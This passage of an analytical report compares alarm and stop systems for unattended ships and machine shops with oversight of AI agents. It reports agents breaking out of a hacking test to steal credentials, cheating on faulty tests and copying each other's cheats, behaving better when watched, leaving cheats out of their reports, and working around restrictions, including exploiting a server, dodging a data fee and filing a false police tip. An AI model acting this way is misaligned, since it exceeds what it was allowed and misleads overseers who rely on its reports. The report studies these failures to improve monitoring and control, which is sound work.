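Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. The July repairs were a stronger response than stopping one run, and the agents got around them within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI would probably have had to halt all such tests until it understood how the agents were communicating. A decision in May might have achieved more, because OpenAI did not start training the experimental model until 11 June, according to the timeline that Willison compiled. The message board and internet access were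 available during that training, and OpenAI believes that training rewards reinforced this kind of behaviour. Waiting may therefore have made the agents more likely to misbehave.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the meantime, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine in the company's cloud. At 17:34, an agent completed the test's original task.

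Five and a half hours is a reasonable time for a security team to work out what an ambiguous alert means. Mazak or Fabco-Air might accept such a delay at night, because a stopped machine does no further damage. But the agents kept working while the responders investigated, and they reached the secrets within the first 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Shutting down the models took longer still. Responders had blocked ExploitGym completely by the end of 20 July, but the experimental model and closely related models were also running elsewhere. OpenAI believed it had shut all of them down by 23 July, then found one more lightly used version and shut it down on 29 July. Unlike a factory manager, who can usually see which machines are running, a company with many copies of a model needs an accurate list of them.

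### The rules for unattended engine rooms

For decades, ships have passed alarms that nobody answers on to someone else. On many ships the engineers leave the engine room at night and rely on alarms to call them back. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Automated Main and Auxiliary Machinery* (1984) reprints the rules for these "periodically unattended machinery spaces" from SOLAS, the international convention on safety at sea. The general requirement is that the ship be as safe as one with people in the engine room and that the owner have documents to prove it.

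The detailed rules cover every link in the chain:

| Link | What SOLAS requires |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Early fire detection in the parts of boilers and engines prone to fire, and monitors for oil mist or bearing temperature on large engines |
| Signal | A standby power supply for the alarms, and an alarm if the normal supply fails |
| Recipient | A connection to the engineers' common rooms and at least one engineer's cabin, and a further alarm if nobody responds within a limited time |
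| Decision | A warning light that stays on until someone corrects the fault, even after someone has accepted the alarm |
| Action | Controls for certain valves that the crew can reach before the space floods, and automatic shutdown for immediately dangerous faults |

The rule on valves requires designers to allow for the time someone needs to reach the controls and use them, which directly applies the chain's inequality.

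Under the escalation rule, an alarm first sounds where the duty engineer should be. If nobody attends to it there within a set time, it sounds where other engineers are resting, so they are alerted even if nobody has noticed that the duty engineer is asleep or ill. The Government of Canada's *Marine Machinery Regulations* still contain the same rule, with the second alarm sounding in the engineers' cabins and common rooms.

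The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, recommended that fire alarms reach both the bridge and the responsible engineer in its *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971). If the bridge was empty because the ship was in port, the alarm had to sound somewhere else where an officer was on duty. IMO also wanted crews to test the detectors with simulated smoke or flames under different engine and ventilation conditions. This is a better test than pressing a button, because moving air can carry smoke away from a detector. It is unknown whether such a test would have exposed the weakness at Andover.

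### Ships with too many alarms

Escalation only works if the people it wakes take the alarm seriously, and on many ships they have little reason to. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) draws on evidence from 65 officers on 15 ships and more than 40 million logged events from the machinery of 11 of them. Five of the 11 were certified for unattended engine rooms or had an equivalent arrangement. On these five, at least one alarm interrupted about 63% of the rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., ranging from 30% to 94% on individual ships.

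At their worst, all 11 ships exceeded a recommended limit of ten alarms in any ten minutes. One cruise ship logged 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second. Another averaged about 2,500 a day, so an engineer working around the clock would have 35 seconds for each one. Some alarms came from equipment unrelated to the ship's safety. A crew member described spa-pool alarms arriving continuously for minutes while operators "take turns sitting and muting them".

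Crews adapt in dangerous ways. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that crews silenced many alarms without acknowledging them. On these systems, a silenced but unacknowledged alarm may not sound again when the reading next crosses the limit. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* reports that some crews also physically bypass alarm circuits. A ship can therefore comply with the escalation rule on paper even though its crew has disabled the alarm that should start the timer.

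These ships were probably better than average, because the researchers chose ones with good safety records. However, the sample is small, and the highest counts came from cruise ships, which have many hotel systems. On most of the ships, the ten most frequent alarms made up more than a quarter of the total, and on one ship they made up 90%. Fixing a few badly adjusted alarms could therefore remove much of the noise.

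The IMO is still considering new standards for alerts on the bridge. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* reports that in January 2026 a professional body for marine engineers asked the IMO for separate engine-room standards, including limits on the number of alarms, because engineers do different work from bridge officers.

### OpenAI's monitoring since July

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second model can read this text for signs of cheating or sabotage. OpenAI already did this for many training runs and for most of its internal coding agents, but not for the tests in the incident. The agents in those tests often reasoned frankly. One wrote that using a leaked credential against Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then continued. Others found the message board, decided the activity was unethical and refused to join, but OpenAI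 doesn't describe any agent warning a person.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all other work with tools as well. The company has also set response times:

- Monitors should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity.
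- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people on call can end the experiment.
- If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

OpenAI is also working on a system to end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't respond. The system resembles the timer on a ship, except that it stops the work instead of waking somebody else.

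If both 30-minute targets are met, a severe alert leads to a pause within about an hour. On 19 July, that would have stopped the agents before they read the secrets. It would have been too slow on 11 July, when agents posted working Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining them, and another agent could have used them immediately. For harm that fast, people have to prevent the first step or have a system that stops it automatically.

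OpenAI says that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because OpenAI tested the monitors on an incident it already understood, and the next problem may look different. Someone would also have had to act on the page. People had two weeks to act on the alert of 27 June, and the break-in still happened. In an outside review published in October, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI was using on 21 July.

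False alarms may be as much of a problem for OpenAI as they are for ships. Suppose monitors check a million runs and wrongly raise a severe alert on one in a thousand. Staff would receive 1,000 false alerts, and spending 30 minutes on each would take 500 hours. They would soon be tempted to dismiss alerts quickly. OpenAI has published response-time targets but not its false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell whether its staff can meet those targets.

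### What it costs to search old logs

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of run logs from training and testing. It found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during one training run that contributed to the experimental model. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. These signs of trouble were already in the logs, but nobody had searched for them in time.

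People could not do such a search by hand. At ten minutes per log, one person would need about 167,000 hours to read a million logs, or more than 80 years of full-time work. OpenAI used AI models to read them and improved the models' ability to recognise the behaviour it now knew about. It has not published what this cost, saying only that it is spending significantly more computing power on monitoring agents' reasoning.

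Reading logs as they appear would take roughly as much computing power as reading them later with the same monitor, so waiting saves little. Investigators who wait do know what to look for. A company needs to do both, because a search in August could use lessons from July that a monitor in June could not have had, but it would be too late to protect Hugging Face.

The response caused the larger known costs and delays, far more than pausing one test in June would have. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI attributes "significant cost and delays" to the security and safety work, but again gives no figure.

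### Alarms that people answer and misjudge

An escalation timer doesn't help when somebody responds promptly but makes the wrong decision. The engineer who saw the fire at Andover responded, as did OpenAI's on-call staff in June. Under a rule like the one on ships, their responses would have stopped the timer.

Suppose a duty engineer answers 90% of alarms and judges 80% of those correctly, so that 72% of alarms lead to the right action. If the system calls a second, equally reliable engineer when the first does not answer, the share of alarms answered rises to 99%. The share that lead to the right action rises only to 79%, because the engineers still misjudge 20% of the alarms they answer.

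Now suppose that the first engineer can't dismiss an alarm without the second engineer's agreement. If their mistakes are independent, both misjudge the same alarm only 4% of the time, and they take the right action about 95% of the time. But if the second engineer accepts the first one's account, that figure falls back to 79%. Escalating a decision therefore helps most when the second person knows something the first doesn't. In June, someone from the team that had seen the forbidden internet access in May would have been a better second reviewer than another member of the on-call staff.

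The SOLAS rule about warning lights could also help. A ship's engineer can accept an alarm, but the light stays on until someone corrects the fault, so the next person on watch can see it and may judge the fault differently. If OpenAI had kept the June alert open, the leaders handling the July outage might have learned about the message board before they let the tests resume.

Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive a severe alert need proof that it is false before they can continue, whereas the on-call staff in June apparently needed a reason to stop the test. The June staff had confirmed that the activity was real, so under the new rule they would have been expected to pause if the monitor had rated the alert as severe. OpenAI gives crossing a critical security boundary as an example of a severe alert, but network activity inside a hacking test might still be rated lower.

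Stopping by default also suits some kinds of work better than others. SOLAS allows a ship's propulsion to shut down automatically only to prevent serious damage, a complete breakdown or an explosion, since a ship without power may drift onto rocks. Pausing a software test loses some computing time, but its operators can usually run it again.

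## How unattended agents differ from unattended machines

Fabco-Air's daytime trials are good evidence of how a job will run at night, because a machine tool cuts the same way whether or not anyone is watching, unless someone has programmed it not to. A supervised trial of an AI agent may be weaker evidence, because the agent may behave differently when its instructions or surroundings reveal that people are testing or monitoring it.

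### Whether models can recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to identify which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which came from real use (333). Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript from real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, the newest in each family scored highest.

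The models were answering a direct question, so the scores don't measure how often a model considers the possibility while working. Some models bring it up unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of doing this rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

Telling a model that its work is real may not convince it. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions said they were serving real users still judged 15% to 55% of the time that they were in a test. They were right, but an agent could have the same suspicion during real work. It might then take risks because it believed its actions had no consequences.

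### What a monitoring notice changes

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, measured how much a model's behaviour changes when it expects someone to check its work. The tasks came from ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems whose tests include a wrong expected answer. A correct program fails that test, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for example by adding a line that returns the wrong answer for that one input. Ghosh gave 60 of these tasks to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, then repeated them with one extra sentence in the instructions:

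| Extra sentence | Tasks on which the agent cheated (of 60) |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass the tests | 1 |

The agent did about as well as before on solvable versions of the tasks.

The most effective sentence didn't mention an observer. The agent may therefore have been responding more to a reminder of the rule than to the risk of getting caught, though Ghosh's data can't separate the two. In a later experiment, Ghosh added a second tool and falsely described it as unrecorded. If the agent had only been avoiding detection, it should have used that tool to cheat. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recording notice and 24 when it had no notice, and it didn't write any of the four cheats with the supposedly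 private tool. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest shift.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran 23 models through 11 simulated workplaces more than 600,000 times. Implying that a person would review the model's actions had small and inconsistent effects. Explicitly telling the models not to do things people would disapprove of had some of the largest effects, which fits Ghosh's result.

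Telling agents that a human is monitoring them can also increase rule-breaking. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, told teams of agents not to discuss their tasks in a shared chat. When they also said that a human auditor reviewed the chat, the share of agents that broke this rule rose from 3.2% to 6.3%. Most posts pointed out a faulty test, so some agents may have been trying to reach the auditor.

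### A model that learned to comply only when watched

Training can produce a much larger difference. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) started with a model they had built to value helping as many users as possible over time and to understand how monitoring works. They then trained it in three simulated jobs where company policy conflicted with helping the customer. In one, the policy required a sales agent to push an expensive plan on customers who needed only the free one.

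Monitoring was on in every training session, and the model earned rewards for doing the task well and following the policy. A model that followed the policy only under monitoring would therefore earn as much as one that always followed it. Before this training, the model followed the policy 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the job. Afterwards, the gap averaged 43 to 95 points and was largest in the sales job.

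This depended on how the researchers had prepared the model. After the same training, a comparison model without the implanted goals showed no such gap in two of the three jobs. It showed some gap in the third, but its written reasoning there was mostly about following the policy. The trained model's behaviour didn't carry over to a separate test about its own replacement. The experiment is good evidence that rewards can strengthen this tendency in a model that already has a little of it, but it doesn't show how many commercial models have it.

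### The dispute over real deployments

AI companies disagree with some outside researchers about how much it matters when a model recognises a test, and they sometimes take a less cautious view than they did before. Anthropic reported in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. For an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic chose not to publish full results from staged scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. It explained that the model had clearly recognised the tests and that the results might not represent its behaviour in real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of another model for the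 same reason.

Researchers have tried to find out whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour by changing that awareness. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave when given a staged opportunity. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing written reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which doing so had at most small effects on their answers.

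These results may conflict because the studies measured different things. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that benchmarks capture separate kinds of awareness. A model could recognise a test and do nothing about it, or act on the recognition without mentioning it.

None of these experiments compared the same real job with and without an observer. That comparison would be the direct equivalent of checking whether Fabco-Air's machines cut differently at night. Until someone makes it, a clean supervised trial shows that an agent can do the job properly, but is weaker evidence that it will when left alone.

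### How cheating spread between agents

Agents that share files or messages can copy each other's methods, as OpenAI's agents could through their message board. A bad method can therefore spread from one agent to another, whereas a worn tool on one lathe doesn't wear out the tool on the next.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. Like Ghosh, Vaid used programming problems with a faulty test. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents they could stop and report the problem instead.

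In the team experiments, agents could open a record of code that their teammates had submitted. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests, including the faulty one. These are results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only their own task | 7% |
| A sentence saying that code passing the tests is accepted, with no teammates' work | 44% |
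| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |

Copying explains only part of the rise from 7% to 94%, because the sentence about acceptance raised cheating to 44% on its own. But when Vaid kept that sentence and added one accepted cheat to a record, the rate rose from 44% to 96%.

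An accepted cheat might encourage other agents to cheat by signalling that it is allowed or by showing them how. The audit note reduced cheating without changing the code on display, which suggests that permission matters. But many agents copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, so seeing a method that worked probably mattered too. This is a problem for a company that relies on catching bad work. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the record cheated.

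Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels showing whether it had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12%.

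Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Some of this gap may come from differences between networks, since warnings reduced both cheating and the number of cheating neighbours. Agents could also start cheating without seeing another agent do it. In a related experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

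The habit of cheating carried over only weakly to new conversations. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove much of the problem, provided the old cheat isn't in the new agent's files.

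### A smaller effect in another experiment

Ozer and colleagues found a much weaker average effect. They ran 420 teams, each with three agents and a scripted fourth member that confessed to cheating, said it had honestly reported its faulty test, or said nothing. With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The confession raised this to 66.2%, and the honest message lowered it to 55.7%.

Cheating rates varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time with a silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest message. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, though more than 90% of their agents read their teammate's message. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message. In most cases it had written the wrong answer into its code before its teammate posted anything.

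The teammate in this experiment also gave less help, because each agent had a different task, so there was no code to copy, and nothing marked the cheat as accepted. Vaid also tested other models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The 94% figure is therefore best read as the result for one susceptible model that could see both a working example and apparent approval. Both studies used only programming tasks with a broken test, and agents may cheat less on other kinds of work.

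Agents sometimes copied their teammate's excuse as well as its cheating. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% called it normal practice after the teammate's confession, compared with 3.4% when the teammate was silent. One DeepSeek agent told the user that it was following "the team's established practice", which it knew about from a single chat message.

### Factories have shared faults too

Agents still resemble machines in that a single fault can affect many of them at once. TSMC's contaminated photoresist spoiled wafers across a plant, and one mistake in a program can affect every robot that runs it. Agents built on the same model have this weakness even if they never communicate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time, 18 of which chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a more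 serious case, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, and many of them responded by sending requests about 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

A fault is harder to remove when agents copy it from one another. TSMC removed the source of new damage when it stopped using the bad batch. But if Vaid had removed the planted cheater after three rounds, dozens of other agents would still have been showing the same cheat to their neighbours. Lasting memory could prolong the problem further. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that a bad entry in an agent's stored records can influence its actions long after the session that produced it.

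But agents can also copy a correction, whereas repairing one lathe doesn't fix the one beside it. In one of Vaid's experiments with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective if they came after the cheat had been accepted in the record, when 82% of agents still cheated.

### Agents that report on their own work

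A lathe makes a part that someone can measure, but an agent often delivers its work with a written account of how it was done. A busy supervisor may read only the account, and some agents have fabricated results in theirs.

Ghosh's agents admitted to cheating, but only when asked. At the end of each run, Ghosh asked the agent to report what it had changed and why, and the agents admitted all 55 cheats in the main study. Before that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats. A supervisor who checked only whether the tests passed would have missed the cheating, but would have found all of it by asking for the same report.

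Reports can also be wrong for part of a run. In a further 40 runs, five agents began by writing a report that the tests had passed, though they had not yet run any. All five later corrected their reports, but a supervisor checking in early would have read a false one. The agents in these runs could edit the log of their own actions, but none did.

Anthropic found more serious cases in simulated deployments, where agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. It was looking for such behaviour, so these cases don't show how common it is. Newer models may be improving. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

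### An AI manager in Project Vend

A company could have a second agent check the first one's account. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an attempt to do this in a real but very small business. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, run by a Claude model they called Claudius. In the first phase, Claudius lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, the companies gave it newer models, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which used the same underlying model.

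Seymour, the shop's manager, set sales targets and required Claudius to get its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these gave up the whole price of an item, while a discount gave up only part of it. Anthropic thought the shop might have started making money despite Seymour.

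The two agents also needed supervision at night. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that the agents had chatted until morning, drifting from business to messages about "eternal transcendence". Seymour was supposed to keep Claudius disciplined, but it joined in, and in one message it celebrated 12 hours and 47 minutes of supposed triumphs. Firmer instructions eventually fixed most of this.

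The two agents also made some of the same business mistakes. When an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both were ready to go ahead. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered an employee a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until a person objected.

Anthropic found that procedures helped more than the manager did. Claudius had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, which led to higher prices and more realistic delivery dates. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, and Claudius could collect payment before ordering. A separate agent for custom clothing and other merchandise also worked well, which Anthropic attributed partly to dividing the work clearly.

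Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, but it is hard to say which change caused this. Anthropic made several improvements over the same period, and its staff had begun to tire of haggling. There was no second shop without a manager for comparison. People still checked purchases and stocked the shelves, and Anthropic had to take back control after Claudius announced that an employee had become chief executive.

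### Why a second copy adds less protection

As with gas detectors and people on an offshore platform, a second reviewer helps less if it misses the same things as the first. Suppose that each reviewer misses 10% of an agent's mistakes, that the reviewers are copies of one model, and that half of those misses come from blind spots they share. Then 5% of all mistakes get past every copy, however many there are. If b is the share of mistakes in the blind spot and x is each copy's chance of missing any other mistake, the share that k copies all miss is:

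b + (1 − b) × x^k

Here b is 5%, and x has to be about 5.3% for a single copy to miss 10% overall. Out of 1,000 mistakes, the reviewers would miss:

| Number of reviewers | Independent errors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 |

The second copy is still useful, but the third adds almost nothing.

How much a reviewer misses when it shares a model with the agent it reviews depends on the kind of mistake. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caught all 55 cheats when Ghosh used it as a judge, although it had written most of them in other runs. Vaid's reviewer also used the same model as the agents it reviewed, and it rejected all but one of their cheats. In both cases, the violations were visible in the code and the reviewer was looking for them. Seymour, by contrast, had to decide whether a customer deserved a refund, and it shared the eagerness to please that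 had led Claudius to ask.

A group of agents also doesn't necessarily pool what its members know. Anthropic asked groups of four to choose between two options and divided the decisive facts among them. With most models, groups picked the better option only 17% to 36% of the time, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 reached about 85%. A manager agent may therefore fail to correct a worker even when one of them has the necessary information.

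Factories can make the same mistake with their instruments. Two gauges set against the same faulty reference will both pass the same bad part, and so will a third. The factory needs a check that goes wrong for different reasons. In Project Vend, this could be as simple as looking up the purchase price in the inventory system, which stayed the same however persuasive the customer was.

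## Machines and agents that stop themselves

In Project Vend, the inventory system showed Claudius what each item had cost, but showing an agent the cost doesn't stop it from selling at a loss. Under Toyota's principle of jidoka, a machine that detects an abnormality stops itself and calls a person. Toyota formed the name from the Japanese word for automation by replacing the character for "movement" with one for "work", which contains the element meaning "person".

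### The loom that stopped

Before his son founded the Toyota car company, Sakichi Toyoda built looms that stopped at once when a thread broke or ran out. A loom without such a device keeps weaving with the thread missing and ruins the cloth, so somebody has to watch it. In a typical mechanism, a thin metal strip hangs on each lengthwise thread. If the thread breaks, the strip falls and stops the loom.

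Once the loom could detect its own faults, a worker no longer had to watch it and could look after many at once. Suppose a loom runs for 60 minutes on average before a thread breaks, and the repair takes two minutes. Each loom then needs two minutes of work in every 62, so one worker could tend at most 31 looms. The practical number is lower because looms sometimes stop at the same time, and some must wait for the worker.

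Jidoka has four steps: detect the abnormality, stop, fix the immediate problem, then find its cause and prevent a repeat. Machines do the first two and people usually do the others. Shigeo Shingo, an engineer who wrote about Toyota's methods, thought machines that could correct their own faults were not worth the cost. He estimated that machines could provide 90% of the benefits of full automation if they only detected faults and stopped.

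In a lights-out factory, the last two steps wait until morning, which is how Pierson of ABA-PGT preferred it.

### Stopping devices in unattended machining

A machine tool running at night usually needs several devices, because each one responds to a different kind of fault:

| Device | What it senses | What it triggers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-breakage detection | Motor load, vibration or sound during a cut, or the tool's length afterwards | A stop or a change to a spare tool | A broken small drill, which barely changes the motor load, or a chipped edge on a tool of the right length |
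| Tool-life limit | Minutes of cutting, or parts made, since the tool was new | A change to an identical spare, or a stop when there are none left | A tool that fails early |
| Measurement in the machine | The position of the part's surfaces, using a touch probe | A correction to later cuts, or a stop | An error in the machine's own movements, which affects the probe too |
| Fire suppression | Heat or flame inside the machine's enclosure | The release of an extinguishing agent and a shutdown | A fire outside the enclosure, or one that starts again later |

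Breakage detection depends on where the shop sets the limit. Suppose the motor load in a normal cut averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 5, and follows a bell curve. A chipped tool raises the average to 118. If the machine makes 600 cuts in a night, two possible limits give these results:

| Load that stops the machine | Chance of a night without a false stop | Chance of missing the chipped tool on one cut |
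|---|---|---|
| 115 | 44% | 27% |
| 120 | 98% | 66% |

The lower limit would stop a healthy machine on more than half of all nights, while the higher one would fail to stop most cuts with the chipped tool. To reduce both kinds of error, a shop needs a better signal, for example from measuring vibration as well as load.

Error rates depend on the tool, the material and the cut, so a shop has to measure its own. It can learn its false-alarm rate in a few nights, since nearly all cuts are normal. The miss rate takes much longer to learn because tools seldom break. Even if a sensor caught all of the first 30 breakages, its true miss rate could be almost 10%.

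Checking the tool's length detects a clean break more reliably. After a cut, the machine moves the tool to a laser beam or a contact switch, and a tool that is too short fails the check. But the break has already happened by then, and the part may be scrap. If each check takes five seconds, 600 checks take 50 minutes of the night.

With a tool-life limit, a machine replaces each tool before it is likely to wear out. If tools last 60 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 15, replacing them after 30 minutes means that only about 2% fail first. But this wastes half of the average tool's life and uses 24 tools in 12 hours of cutting. The same job would need 1,440 tools over FANUC's 720 hours, which is one reason Mazak's machining manager was cautious about the 720-hour figure.

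A touch probe can catch a part that is the wrong size while it is still in the machine. However, the machine measures with the same axes it used for cutting. If heat has lengthened one of them, the cut and the measurement may both be wrong by the same amount, and the part passes. Shops can guard against this by also probing a block of known size. Automatic correction is also risky, because a metal chip under the probe can make a part measure as oversized. If the machine adjusts its next cut to match, it removes too much metal and ruins the part, so the shop should limit how much the machine may correct on its own.

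Fire suppression matters most where machines use cutting oil, which a hot chip or a spark from a broken tool can ignite. The system has to stop the oil pump as well as release gas, or the pump will keep feeding the fire. The choice of gas depends on the metal, because magnesium keeps burning in carbon dioxide.

### An agent that kept trying

Unlike a loom with a broken thread, an agent that meets an obstacle can usually try something else. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security business, describes companies moving from AI tools that advise people to agents that carry out whole operations. One of its cases is about such an agent getting stuck.

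*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) summarises the case of an agent that reconciled anomalies in a global financial-services company's accounting ledger, with permission to read and change the billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a database's marker for a missing entry, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent then looped through one correction after another, making more than 15,000 calls to paid services in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

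No attacker was involved. The agent made more than four calls a second at about $3.30 each, and the cost was high mainly because it kept making calls. Unlike the agent, a loom that kept running after its thread broke would have used thread at its normal rate.

Retrying is often sensible, such as when FANUC's camera fails to find a part, but each failure makes the next attempt less likely to work. Suppose nine out of ten faults are temporary, and each retry clears a temporary fault half the time. After five failed retries, there is a 78% chance that the fault is permanent, and after ten, the chance is 99%. With a limit of between five and ten retries, the agent would therefore abandon few faults that more retries could clear, and it would then leave the record for a person.

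### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

Agents also find ways around obstacles that somebody put there on purpose. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction on data that required an access token or a fee
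- using web-address shorteners to get past the limits of a tool for fetching pages

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) details several of the cases. Claude Mythos Preview needed a tool on a university's website for a scientific analysis but could not reach it. It found a script on the server that would return any file, used it to get the script's own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a researcher's statistics project when it took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

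Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company defines it as working around a restriction "instead of stopping" when Claude cannot complete a task as given. A human researcher might also look for a workaround, but would probably recognise that running commands on someone else's server was going too far.

The false police tip, the best-known case, is different because nothing was blocking the model. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote that it might have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, though the page had no description of a suspect, and submitted the form. Its instructions banned logging in, entering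 personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't mention forms in general. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

The model sent the tip at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October (8 October by Anthropic's account). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached an investigator. The only effective safeguard was therefore the recipient's, which Anthropic could not have counted on.

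Anthropic says all the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built tools that blocked every case in the report when it tested them, but the test, like OpenAI's test of its monitors, covered only known cases. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification.

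One of Anthropic's other safeguards closely follows jidoka. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) that checks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also had monitors search the logs of recent tests, and they found several badly configured environments, which gave its engineers underlying problems to fix.

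### Limits on spending and steps

The simplest way to make an agent stop itself is to limit how much it may spend or how many steps it may take. Like a tool-life limit, this counts use and does not measure whether the work is going well.

Churchill, whose firm runs agents unattended for days at a time, argues that the limit must apply before each paid call. With a limit of $500, the accounting agent would have stopped after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds. With only a spending alert, the agent would have kept making four calls a second until somebody read the alert and acted.

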